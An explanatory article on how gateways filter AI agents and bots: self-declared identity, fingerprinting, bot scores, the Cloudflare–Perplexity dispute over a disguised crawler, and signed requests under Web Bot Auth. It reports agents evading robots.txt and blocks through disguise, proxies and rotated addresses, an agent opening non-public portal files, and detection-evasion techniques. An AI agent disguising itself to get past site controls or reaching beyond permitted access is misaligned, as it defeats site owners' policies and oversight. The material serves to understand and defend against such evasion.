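# Can Traffic Filtering Enforce Usage Policy on AI Agents Without Trusting What They Declare?

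## Agents, gateways and the claims agents make about themselves

A gateway is a filter outside an AI agent that the agent's requests pass through. It can allow a request, slow it, challenge it, charge for it or block it. Website owners and companies use gateways to enforce a usage policy, which sets who may access a service, what visitors may do there and what they may do afterwards with what they obtain. Site owners were filtering automated traffic long before language models existed. The newer difficulty is that many automated visitors now work for a particular person and use an ordinary browser, and much of the readily available information about them comes from the visitors themselves, who can give a false name or none.

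Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the lowest price for a coffee grinder, and the assistant looks at three shops. Each shop receives an encrypted connection from an IP address, then a request for the product page with a few lines of text in which the client software describes itself. A shopper, a shopper's agent and a rival's price-monitoring program can all produce that request. The shop may want to admit the first two and keep the rival out, and its gateway has a fraction of a second to determine how to treat the request. Most agent visits are of this kind. HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot detection, found that 85% of agent requests to the sites and apps it protects in October 2026 went to product and search pages, and 1.9% to checkout and payment pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*.

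### Kinds of agent

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a measurement study from the University of California, Davis, sorts AI visitors into four kinds. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collect text for training language models. Search crawlers, such as Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot, build an index that a chatbot can later use to find pages. Fetchers, such as Perplexity-User, retrieve a page when a chatbot's user asks something that requires it. Browsing agents are language models that operate a web browser to carry out a task for a user.

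A fetcher sent to the coffee grinder's page would typically just download its raw text. A browsing agent works in a loop. The model receives the current state of the page as structured text, a screenshot or both, and chooses an action such as a click or a keystroke. Software carries out the action in the browser, and the model receives the new state. This lets the agent pick a colour from a menu, put the grinder in the cart and fill in the delivery form. Because the browser is real, it also runs the page's scripts, which the simplest scrapers cannot do.

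Where an agent's browser runs matters a good deal to a gateway. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on data-centre hardware) with its own browser, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Its requests therefore come from data centres. The detection company DataDome examined a sample of these requests and found that 99.3% came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026).

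Other browsing agents run on the user's own machine, either as an extension (Claude for Chrome) or as a whole browser (Perplexity's Comet). Their requests can leave through the household's connection, and many carry the same generic description as any browser built on Chrome's code, so Wang and colleagues hold that neither the address nor the description distinguishes these agents from a person. The agents may also have access to whatever the user's browser stores. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) lists credentials, email, calendars and financial accounts. A local agent may therefore reach the shop's site already logged in to an account the customer has held for ten years.

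### What an agent declares

Self-declared metadata is information a client gives about itself that a site cannot check from the statement alone. The four most important items differ in who can falsify them.

The User-Agent string is the line client software sends to identify itself. OpenAI's training crawler sends one that contains "GPTBot/1.4" and a link to its documentation. Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest filtering networks, warns developers that any client can send any string. A scraper may use GPTBot's name to get past a site that admits GPTBot, but the site can catch this by checking whether the request came from one of OpenAI's addresses. A browsing agent that presents itself as plain Chrome is harder to catch because the string gives the site nothing to check. Such an agent may simply be using the browser's default string, with no intent to deceive.

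Published address ranges are lists of the IP addresses an operator's crawlers use. OpenAI publishes a separate list for each of its bots, and Google also gives the domain names for its fetchers' addresses, which a site can look up. An outsider has trouble forging an address because the server sends its reply there, and an impostor elsewhere never receives it. However, the operator can leave addresses off the list or publish no list. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) gives official lists for the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Apple but has no verified list for Meta-ExternalAgent and Meta-WebIndexer. This gap is large, since DataDome attributed 49.7% of the AI agent requests on its network in the third quarter of 2026 to those two crawlers. A list of company addresses also cannot cover an agent on somebody's laptop. Web Bot Auth,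 a proposed standard by which an agent signs its requests, would give sites a check that does not depend on addresses.

An agent that says it complies with robots.txt is making a promise about its conduct. A website's owner uses this file, kept at the root of the site, to list which named clients should stay away from which pages. About 13% of 668,523 sites in a September 2026 sample from the HTTP Archive had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, describe the file as advisory and note that many bots, some from AI companies, ignore it.

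Operators also disagree about what they have promised:

- Anthropic undertakes to obey the file for its training crawler, its search crawler and its fetcher, and deals separately with the browser it hosts for users.
- OpenAI applies it to GPTBot and its search crawler, but writes of its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, that the rules "may not apply" because a user started the visit. OpenAI dropped the earlier wording, which had covered the fetcher too, in December 2025, as PPC Land reported.
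- Google states that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, and its browsing agent, Google-Agent, belongs to that class according to PPC Land.

A site can check the promise by comparing its logs with its rules. If a client with GPTBot's name and one of OpenAI's addresses opens a forbidden page, OpenAI has broken the promise. But this check requires a name, and Search Engine Journal pointed out that Muse doesn't provide one that robots.txt rules can match.

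The stated purpose is the weakest of the four claims. An operator assigns a purpose to each bot's name, such as training, search or answering a user's question, but only the operator knows how a page is used after it is downloaded. Even an honest operator can use one request for two purposes. OpenAI says that if a site allows both its training crawler and its search crawler, it may use the results of a single crawl for both. In such a case, the site cannot verify the purpose from the request. It would need a contract with a right of audit, or evidence of its content later appearing where it should not.

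### Where a gateway stands, and what it has to enforce

Most gateways in the public dispute stand in front of a website and receive requests from people and programs, including agents, that may have no prior relationship with the site. The site owner usually rents the filter. Fayolle and colleagues cite a W3Techs count that found 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026, though not all of them used it to filter bots. Such a gateway can monitor only visitors' activity on the sites it protects.

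A company can also place a gateway between its own agents and its tools. For example, a retailer might let a purchasing agent query the stock database and place orders. The retailer issues the agent's credentials and controls the network route, so it knows which agent is calling and can inspect each call in full. This mostly settles the question of identity, but a correctly identified agent may still do something its owner forbids, for instance after reading a web page in which an attacker has planted instructions.

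Muse has a related filter on the operator's side. Meta (2026) writes that a separate "Sentinel" agent runs on the same machine, isolated from Muse at the system level, and that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. If Meta's account of its own product is accurate, a Muse request for the price of a coffee grinder passes through two filters serving different interests, Meta's on the way out and the shop's on the way in.

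Usage policies mix three kinds of rule, which require very different things from a gateway. Access rules limit who may enter ("no training crawlers"), so the gateway must identify the type of visitor. Rules on observable conduct limit what any visitor does on the site, such as how many pages it may open in a minute, and the gateway only needs to count. Rules on purpose or later use cover why a visitor comes or what happens to the material afterwards, as when a shop forbids competitors to use its prices to undercut it. Anthropic began to recognise a machine-readable "no AI training" signal on October 30, 2026, which lets a site express a rule of this last kind but relies on Anthropic to comply. A single sentence of policy can combine all three kinds, as in "shoppers' agents may read up to a hundred prices a day for personal comparison", which restricts the visitor, the volume and the use.

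### How much of the traffic is agents

Estimates of the automated share of web traffic range from well over half to a fraction of one percent, mostly because they count different things. Cloudflare put bots at 57.5% of traffic in June 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Do AI bots now outnumber humans online?*. That figure counts requests, and a program can make hundreds in the time a person reads one page. It also includes every kind of bot. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, reported that the device-detection company 51Degrees put AI bots alone at 13%.

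Browsing agents are a far smaller group. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted visitors instead of requests, and only those whose software ran the page's scripts. Of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days to late November 2026, 44% were bots and 0.2% were AI agents browsing for a person. With the bots removed, about one visitor in 300 was an agent. Packer discloses that he sells the detection service that produced these numbers, and that they come from a few dozen customers who probably signed up because they had a bot problem. A low count does little to help him sell the service, which is some reason to believe it.

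DataDome's figures, from a much larger network, show a similar pattern. It recorded nearly 25 billion AI agent requests in the third quarter of 2026, most of them from crawlers. Agentic browsers made 58.2 million requests in September, and even three months at that level would have been less than 1% of the quarter's total. Their traffic is growing steeply, however, up from 12.5 million requests in August.

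The detection systems behind all these counts can measure only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature (Fortune, 2026), so they count an agent that passes for a person as human. The figures for browsing agents are probably too low, by an unknown amount.

### Two rates

Two numbers describe how well a gateway sorts its visitors. The detection rate is the share of forbidden visitors it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of permitted visitors it flags. The table below uses the example of an invented shop that admits people and forbids browsing agents. Excluding ordinary bots, the shop has 30,000 visitors, and one in 300 is an agent, which is Packer's proportion.

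| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing agents (forbidden) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| People (permitted) | 299 | 29,601 | 29,900 |

The detection rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 299 out of 29,900, or 1%. Even at these rates, about three in four of the visitors the gateway flagged (299 of 389) are people, because people far outnumber agents. If the shop admitted shoppers' agents, every such agent the gateway stopped would also count as a false positive.

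### Four views and three questions

Site owners, filtering companies, agent makers and researchers can take one of four views on how sites should treat agents. The first is that a gateway should ignore what visitors declare and judge them by network traces and behaviour, which are harder to fake than a name. The second is that agents should prove cryptographically who is responsible for them, and sites should treat unsigned agents as unknown. The third, more permissive view is that sites should treat an agent as the user it serves and admit it if they admit the user. The fourth is that sites should restrict actions instead of classifying visitors, so that the same restrictions apply to a bulk download or a purchase whoever attempts it.

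These views differ on three factual questions. Can a filter distinguish agents' traffic from people's, even when the agent runs in the user's own browser? How many legitimate visitors does a filter block by mistake at the settings sites actually use? And can a visitor's purpose be inferred from its requests, when a shopper's agent and a rival's price monitor may open the same page?

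## The case for judging visitors by observed behaviour

Filtering companies hold that a gateway should judge a client by how it connects, loads a page and uses it, whatever name the client gives. Some academics agree. Fayolle and colleagues conclude that defences that rely on bots to identify themselves and cooperate are unlikely to remain effective. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that sites need to recognise agents by the traces they leave instead of relying on robots.txt.

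Visitors can alter almost any of these traces if they work at it, so the case for judging them by behaviour rests on how hard that is. Giving a false name takes no effort or money, but faking traces takes some, and making them all agree takes more. Pope, in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, Cloudflare's account of its newest detection engine, concedes that a determined attacker will always get through. Cloudflare says it aims to make the attempt too slow and expensive to be worthwhile.

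### One request through the filter

When a request for the coffee grinder's page arrives, the first information available to the gateway is the IP address. The gateway can look up which organisation's network the address belongs to, and reputation services add whether that network is a data centre and whether the address has a record of abuse. A data-centre address suggests a program, because few people shop from one. But the makers of hosted agents can avoid being labelled this way. Fayolle and colleagues sent six browsing agents to their own test sites, and the hosted versions of two of them, Browser Use and Skyvern, arrived through 35 and 34 different networks. The reputation service marked only 2% and 1% of their addresses as hosting, because both companies route traffic through residential proxies. An address with a good reputation can also help an obvious bot get through. The command-line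 tool cURL got past Cloudflare's free bot filter while giving its real name in the User-Agent string, and the researchers believe this was probably because it was running on a university network with a good reputation.

The TLS fingerprint comes next, before the client has asked for a page. To open an encrypted connection, the client sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods and extensions it supports. The list depends on the client's software library, and JA4 condenses it into a short code that the gateway can check against the browser named in the User-Agent string. A client that claims to be Chrome on an iPhone but sends another library's list is probably an impostor, according to *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026). This check would catch a rival's price monitor if it were a simple script with a false name, but not if it ran a real copy of Chrome. The agents that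 Fayolle and colleagues ran on their own machines often had the same JA4 codes as browsers operated by people.

Kang and colleagues rank TLS as the hardest layer to fake, since a forger would have to customise the browser's encryption software. They did not test this claim, and it looks too optimistic. Their own survey of earlier work mentions utls, a free library that can imitate the message any client sends to open a TLS connection. A scraper that runs genuine Chrome doesn't need to forge anything. Running a full browser costs more than running a script, and the difference is small for one page but considerable for ten million.

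Once the connection is open, every request carries headers, and the gateway can check whether they contradict each other. Browsers built on Chrome's code identify themselves in both the User-Agent string and newer headers called client hints. Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each on an instrumented website and found that the two descriptions disagreed in 93% of requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. In 89% of requests from Browser Use, another of the six, the headers that indicate what a request is for formed combinations that the researchers consider impossible for a real browser. One such combination is an image request marked as coming from no page, although browsers load embedded images only from within a page.

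Kang and colleagues judge that faking headers takes moderate effort, because a developer must change how the automation framework builds its requests. Their paper describes these particular faults, so developers could presumably now fix them in a routine update. The check also catches only headers that misdescribe the browser, so it misses an agent that runs in the shopper's own Chrome and sends accurate headers.

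After the page loads, the gateway's script can gather a browser fingerprint, which includes the screen size, fonts, plugins, permissions and number of processor cores. A client's failure to run the script is also informative. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's hosted browsing agent, always had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, and no other tool had that screen size. Cloudflare (2020) described another check, then in private beta, that has the browser draw a hidden picture. The result depends on the graphics hardware and drivers, so it can show that a client is misreporting its browser or device.

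It is harder to keep all these values consistent than to change one of them. For example, the stealth mode of Crawl4AI, an open-source crawling tool, reported its notification permission as "default", which is not a standard value. Fayolle and colleagues found that stealth modes often made agents more conspicuous. An agent working inside the shopper's own browser avoids this problem because the script reads the attributes of the shopper's real machine.

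A site can observe a visitor's behaviour on the page only once the visitor does something. Kang and colleagues recorded pointer movements, clicks, scrolling and keystrokes on seven pages, and found that agents behaved differently because of how they were built. Skyvern filled in a text field without pressing a key, because it inserts text directly into the page. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents work from screenshots, so they moved the pointer and typed each character. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it.

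Behavioural evidence may arrive too late. In the same experiment, headers and TLS were the most useful signals during the first few requests, and behaviour caught up as actions accumulated. A fetcher that downloads the grinder's page and leaves gives the gateway no behaviour to examine, and a price monitor already has the price by the time its odd scrolling can be noticed. Kang and colleagues suggest putting an unimportant page before the valuable content so that the gateway can observe visitors there first, though this would add a step for every shopper. They expect human movement to take a fair amount of effort to imitate because its fine detail is hard to reproduce, but they also left testing this to future work.

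Some patterns appear only across many visits or many sites. A price monitor can spread its requests over thousands of home IP addresses and send so few from each that none exceeds a limit. Pope writes that Cloudflare, which analyses more than a trillion requests a day, compares traffic over several time windows. A short window catches a sudden burst, while a longer one can reveal the same behaviour at thousands of apparently unrelated addresses and tie them to a single source. To evade this, an operator has to buy more addresses, vary its software and work more slowly. However, if thousands of shoppers installed the same agent, their visits would also look alike, and the gateway would need some way to distinguish a popular product from a coordinated attack.

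According to Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines*, the company also offers an optional engine that records a baseline of a single site's normal traffic and flags requests that depart from it, whatever their User-Agent string. The engine needs no examples of known bots, so it can detect new kinds, but it can also flag new kinds of visitors that the site would welcome.

### From signals to a score

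Cloudflare reduces these signals to one score for each request, from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human), according to its *Bot scores*. Scores from 2 to 29 count as "likely automated" and scores from 30 to 99 as "likely human". Fixed rules produce some scores, such as the 1 given to a request that matches a known malicious fingerprint, and a machine-learning model produces most of the others.

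Cloudflare built its early models with CatBoost, a software library that combines many small decision trees. Each tree puts a request through a few questions, such as whether a header is present or how many requests came from the same address, and ends in a number. During training, the library adds trees one at a time, and each new tree reduces the errors left by the earlier ones. To judge a new request, the model adds up the trees' numbers to get a sum *s* and converts it into a probability that the client is human:

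*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose three trees give −1.2, −0.9 and +0.3 (a real model has far more trees). The sum is −1.8, which gives a probability of about 0.14. If the score were proportional to the probability, the request would get a 14 and count as likely automated. In 2020 Cloudflare was examining more than 250 attributes of a request and said that a model took less than 50 microseconds to run, fast enough to score every request before answering it.

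Cloudflare's newer engine, Adaptive Intelligence, retrains continuously on live traffic, whereas the earlier models stayed fixed for months or years. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Adaptive Intelligence to rewrite bot rules on the fly* (2026) reports that the engine launched on August 31, 2026 and that it writes and discards its own blocking rules. But Pope's announcement lists that ability among the features still to come.

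A bot score estimates whether a client is automated, not whether the site permits it. A shopper's agent and a rival's price monitor are both programs, so even a perfect model would give both a low score, and a shop that wants to admit only the agent needs more information. Cloudflare supplies some of it by separately marking verified bots such as Googlebot after checking their claimed identity, for instance against the IP addresses their operators publish. The system therefore still uses declarations to decide which low-scoring visitors to admit.

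### Where the training labels come from

A model of this kind learns from past requests labelled "bot" or "human". Nobody can establish the correct label for billions of requests, so filtering companies use substitutes. Shah and Tatoris explain in *Evolving our machine learning to stop mobile bots*, an earlier Cloudflare post, that the company's first model learned from the User-Agent strings of common bots, which in effect meant starting with bots that identified themselves. Later models took their bot examples from requests caught by fixed rules and from verified bots. Their human examples came from visitors who had logged in or solved a challenge such as a CAPTCHA.

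Self-identified bots therefore shaped what the model classifies as a bot. A model can still recognise a scraper that removes GPTBot's name but keeps a crawler's network behaviour. The method is weaker against visitors that show little of that behaviour, such as an agent working in somebody's own Chrome, which has very little in common with GPTBot.

The human labels can be wrong, and this problem will probably grow. Under the rules that Shah and Tatoris describe, an agent would count as human if it solved a challenge or worked in an account its user had already logged in to. Two of the six agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested got past every defence on the test sites, including CAPTCHA. If enough visits by such agents were labelled human in the training data, the model would learn to classify their traces as human.

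Cloudflare has already had trouble with a gap in its examples of human visitors. Many phone apps cannot display a CAPTCHA, so their users rarely appeared among the visitors who had solved one, and the model performed worse on app traffic. Shah and Tatoris report false positive rates of 28.7% to 40.7% on one customer's unusual mobile traffic, falling to nearly zero after Cloudflare added verified app traffic to the training data. All of these figures are the company's own, but the high rates are easier to believe because admitting them was against its interest.

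DataDome labels requests using signature rules and behaviour, then applies any "bot" label to the same visitor's earlier requests. If a client is identified as a bot on its tenth request, the first nine are labelled "bot" too. This teaches the model to catch bots sooner, but DataDome acknowledges that some requests then have identical features and opposite labels. No model can classify all of those requests correctly from those features.

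These difficulties are a reason to be cautious about the accuracy figures vendors advertise. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), a study that ran BotD and another commercial detector on a test site, notes that BotD's maker claims an accuracy of 99.5%. Neither vendor discloses which browser attributes its detector uses. Accuracy also depends heavily on the mix of visitors. In the invented shop described earlier, with one browsing agent in every 300 visitors, a filter that flagged nobody would be 99.7% accurate.

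### From a score to a response

The site owner decides what happens at each score. The shop might allow visitors that score 30 or higher, challenge those that score lower, and block those that score 1 at the checkout. If it raises the threshold from 30 to 50, it will catch more agents but inconvenience more people.

A challenge suits doubtful cases because a person the filter wrongly flagged can still get in. The result also gives the filtering company another label. Blocking is more final, and it shows a bot's operator that the disguise has failed. Pope says that, for this reason, Adaptive Intelligence can recognise a bot by some signal without visibly reacting to it. This makes the filter harder to study, both for attackers and for legitimate visitors who want to know what went wrong.

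Between these responses, a site can slow a visitor down. Cloudflare lets customers write small programs that delay a reply or send false content to clients with low scores. Another method is proof of work, in which the visitor's browser must solve a computational puzzle before entering. Anubis, a free proof-of-work tool, has the browser compute cryptographic checksums. One shopper barely notices the computation, but a crawler collecting a million pages may have to repeat it a million times.

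A gateway can require proof of work, which makes a visitor do some computation, without knowing who the visitor is. Charging money based on a score is harder. The gateway can reply that a page requires payment, but it then needs an account to bill or a payment from the client, and a score of 14 provides neither.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, of disguising its crawlers to get past blocks. The dispute shows what network evidence can add when a visitor's declaration is unreliable, and how much others may have to trust the filtering company. Corral, Singhal and colleagues write in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that the investigation began with complaints from Cloudflare's customers. These customers had excluded Perplexity in robots.txt and set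 firewall rules against its two declared clients, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. They could see that the blocks worked, but Perplexity still had their content.

Cloudflare then bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody had made public. It put up a robots.txt file that forbade all automated access and added firewall rules against the declared clients. When its staff asked Perplexity's answer engine about the domains, the answers contained detailed information about their pages.

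According to Corral and colleagues, Perplexity's declared client visited first, and after a block, another client appeared that presented itself as Chrome on macOS. This second client used addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges, changed them in response to the restrictions, and came from different networks. Cloudflare reports finding it on tens of thousands of domains and estimates that it made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared client. When a block stopped the disguised client, Perplexity's answers drew on other websites and became less specific.

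Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, read the robots.txt file and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the prohibition and showed a block page instead, the fetcher stopped again, and Cloudflare saw no other client try afterwards. ChatGPT is a useful control because it shows that the test does not produce a positive result for every answer engine. But the result describes OpenAI's conduct in August 2025, before the company changed its robots.txt policy for the fetcher.

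Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added signatures of the disguised client to the rule that blocks AI crawlers. It said its existing system had already scored all of this client's activity as automated, and that the client had failed its challenges. No outsider has confirmed either claim in the published exchange.

Perplexity denied the accusation. In a post on X, quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, it said that Cloudflare had apparently confused it with unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for "less than 45,000 daily requests". Its other possible explanation, quoted by PC Gamer, was that Cloudflare had wanted publicity and had picked a well-known customer to get it. Perplexity also argued that its visits served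 users' questions and were not crawling, but that concerns what an agent should be allowed to do more than who sent these requests.

Cloudflare's evidence on access is strong. The pages were new and hard to find, the declared clients were blocked, and Perplexity's answers still included their content. If Cloudflare described the set-up correctly, some undeclared client must have fetched the content and passed it to Perplexity. It matters little to the site owner whether that client ran on Perplexity's machines or a supplier's. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* observed that Perplexity's longer reply reframed the central accusation instead of disputing it. That seems fair on access, since Perplexity, by giving a figure for BrowserBase, conceded that some of its requests travel through a third party.

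The attribution of 3 to 6 million daily requests to Perplexity is much less certain. Cloudflare had to find some trace of the client on its test domains and then search for the same trace across its network. It published the client's User-Agent string, but that string describes an ordinary copy of Chrome and cannot identify Perplexity. Corral and colleagues say the rest of the identification used machine learning and network signals, but they did not publish the features. If the trace was common to all of BrowserBase's browsers, requests from any BrowserBase customer could have matched it. By Perplexity's account, its share would then be at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare counted.

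Such a mistake is technically plausible. Kang and colleagues found that the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had almost identical TLS and header traces in their experiment, and they warn that their method could not distinguish two agents with the same underlying system and decision process. A fingerprint identifies software and infrastructure, which several companies can share. But Perplexity's evidence is no better than Cloudflare's, because it gave its own figure of 45,000 without records that an outsider could check. Comparing BrowserBase's customer logs with Cloudflare's unpublished features could probably settle the question.

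A site that forbids all automated access only needs to recognise that the client is a program, regardless of who sent the requests. Cloudflare says its scores did this. Removing Perplexity from the verified list, however, penalised a named company, so it depended on Cloudflare being right about who had sent the requests. The removal also affected only the traffic that Perplexity had declared, since the disguised client had never used the verified name.

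## The case for requiring cryptographic proof of identity

Cloudflare and Perplexity could not agree on who had sent several million requests a day because nothing in the requests tied them to a sender. Some engineers conclude that agents should prove who is responsible for them. A gateway could then apply its rules to a verified operator instead of guessing from signals such as screen size and scrolling. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the leading proposal, Web Bot Auth, in which operators cryptographically sign every request their bots send. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

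Proponents argue that cryptographic signatures would fix several faults of the older methods of identifying agents. An agent may need to present itself as Chrome for pages to display properly, and a signature lets it do that while still identifying itself. An operator that rents cloud servers could also keep its identity when its IP addresses change, without having to agree on a password with every site its agents visit.

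### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth uses a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software with the private key can compute a signature *σ* = Sign(private key, *m*) for any text *m*. Anyone can run Verify(public key, *m*, *σ*), which succeeds only if the text and the signature match. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature from the public key alone.

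The procedure has five steps:

1. The operator publishes its public keys in a directory, usually a small file at a fixed path on its own domain.
2. For each request, the agent's software assembles the text *m*. This must include the domain of the site (or the page's full address), the address of the key directory, the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a label that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
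3. The software signs the text and adds three headers to the request: the signature, a list of what it covers, and the directory's address.
4. The gateway fetches the directory, or uses a copy it has stored, and finds the key with the matching identifier.
5. The gateway rebuilds *m* from the request it actually received and checks the signature and the times.

The result is "verified", "invalid" or "unverified". "Unverified" means the gateway cannot decide, for example because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major want gateways to keep this result separate from "invalid", since an outage is not evidence against the sender.

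The fourth step is vulnerable if a gateway looks up stored keys by identifier alone. An attacker could publish its own key on its own domain, then sign a request that names OpenAI's directory. If the gateway had already stored the attacker's key, it would accept the signature and attribute the request to OpenAI. OpenAI would have no way to notice, because the gateway would never have contacted its directory. The draft therefore requires gateways to look up the directory and the key as a pair.

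### One signed request

Suppose a shopper's assistant requests the coffee grinder's page and signs the following items:

| Signed item | Value |
|---|---|
| Site | shop.example |
| Method | GET (read a page) |
| Path | /grinders/42 |
| Key directory | assistant.example |
| Signed at | 14:00:00 |
| Expires at | 14:01:00 |
| Key identifier | a checksum of the public key |
| Label | web-bot-auth |

If someone along the way changes the path to /grinders/43, the gateway rebuilds the text with the new path and the check fails. The check also fails if someone sends the signed request to a different shop, because the text includes the site's name.

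However, the signature protects only what the agent signs, and signing the method and path is optional. If an agent signs only the required minimum, its signature works for any page and any action on that site until it expires. The items in the table also leave out the request body, which in an order might hold the quantity and delivery address. To protect the body, the agent must add a checksum of it and sign that too. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated requests only read pages.

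An exact copy is harder to stop. If another client resends the whole request at 14:00:30, every item matches and the gateway accepts it. Encryption hides the request from most outsiders, but a proxy that handles it on the shop's behalf can read the signature. The copy in this example stops working after a minute, but the draft recommends a lifetime of up to 24 hours, which leaves far more time for misuse. A site can demand a nonce, a random value that it accepts only once. It must then remember each nonce until the signature expires and share that record among the servers that check signatures. The draft leaves this to each site.

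Anyone who steals the private key can sign new requests. The operator's only remedy is to delete the key from its directory, and a gateway may keep accepting the key until its stored copy of the directory expires. The example directory in the draft lets gateways keep a copy for a day.

### The standard and its first users

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the subject. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter page, the group planned to submit an authentication standard for approval in April 2026 and operational guidance in August, but it is behind schedule. The draft by Meunier and Major appeared as a working-group document on September 1, 2026, and had not yet gone to the steering group that approves standards, so its details can still change.

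Members have also disagreed about what the standard is for. According to the IETF (2025) minutes, three participants at a November meeting in Montréal objected to the drafts and asked the group to define the problem and the use cases first. One of them, Eric Rescorla, later co-wrote a competing proposal, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), in which a bot proves only that it belongs to a vetted group, without revealing which member it is. The IETF (2026) agenda for a July meeting gave the two proposals 40 minutes each.

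In August 2025, before the standard was finished, Cloudflare launched a category called signed agents, which Lee describes in *The age of agents*. To qualify, an agent must generally take direction from end users, run on infrastructure or a remote browser that signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and comply with Cloudflare's policy for signed agents. Its maker applies through a form. Cloudflare's older category, verified bots, is for programs, such as GPTBot, that work for their own operator.

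The first four members adopted signing for two kinds of product. ChatGPT agent and Goose, an open-source product of the payments company Block, are agents. BrowserBase and Anchor Browser rent out remote browsers for other companies' agents. Cloudflare also signs requests from Browser Rendering, its own rented browser.

Cloudflare still treats a signed agent as a bot. Lee writes that Browser Rendering always receives a bot score of 1, the lowest possible, so a shop that blocks low scores would block it unless the shop made an exception for signed agents. At launch, Cloudflare said that enterprise customers would soon be able to write rules for signed agents as a category.

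Meunier and Major wrote in September 2026 that most web requests carry no signature. This is weak evidence about how many agents sign, because the browsers people use don't sign either.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at a given address signed specific parts of a request. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the site has authorised the request. Even a domain that contains a famous company's name could belong to anyone, so a site has to learn from some other source that a domain is OpenAI's.

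The signature may also come from a supplier rather than the agent's operator. Perplexity suggested that Cloudflare had mistaken other BrowserBase customers' traffic for Perplexity's. If BrowserBase had signed all those requests with one key, the signatures would have shown that they came from BrowserBase's browsers, but not which customer had rented them. The draft allows both the agent's operator and the remote browser to sign a request, which would help if both were willing. But the browser's signature would show only that it had forwarded a request the agent had signed, not that the operator had authorised the browser to act for it, because the draft leaves delegation to other standards.

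The signature also does not identify the user. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role, since a key tied to one person would let sites track that person. If a million shoppers use the same assistant, the shop may see the same key for all of them, and it could not use that key to limit each shopper to a hundred prices a day. If a rival used the assistant to monitor prices, blocking the shared key would also block every shopper who used the assistant.

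An agent can also sign its stated purpose. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard headers in which an agent declares its identity, the person it represents and its intent. Meunier and Major give an intent header as an example of something extra an agent might sign. The signature would prove that a holder of the operator's key made the statement and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the statement was true. An agent that monitors prices could still sign a header giving its purpose as "personal shopping".

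A signed falsehood is still more useful to the shop than an unsigned one. If the shop later finds its prices in a rival's product and can trace them to the agent's visits, the signature makes it hard for the operator to deny having made the false statement. This helps only after the misuse, and only against an operator with a reputation or a contract to lose.

Sites would also struggle to write rules about signed purposes, because agents have no common terms for them. One operator might write "shopping" and another "price comparison" for the same task. The IETF group's charter rules out work on a vocabulary of bots' intents. Under the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft, operators would publish a description of each agent that includes its purpose and expected request rate, but these would also be the operator's own statements.

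Proof of identity does not guarantee good conduct. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. A valid signature could have linked the visit to OpenAI and helped the portal's staff know whom to call, but they could not have used it to predict which files the agent would open. To keep the agent out of those files, the portal needed controls on the files themselves.

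### Proof that a language model is taking part

A signature does not even show that the client is an agent, because an ordinary script can use an agent's key. Scripts can send junk in bulk at almost no cost, so a service may want to admit agents but not scripts. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes that such a service ask for "proof of agentness", meaning evidence that the client is using a language model's output to interpret information, choose an action or write a response.

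The main test works like a CAPTCHA in reverse. The service picks random names and values, inserts them into a template to produce a report of several hundred words, and asks a question about it. The service can calculate the answer directly from its structured data, but the client has to work it out from the prose. Eight language models each attempted the same 100 challenges and got 772 of the 800 answers right, or 96.5%. Their median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. Two simple scripts using keywords and fixed patterns scored 21% and 4%.

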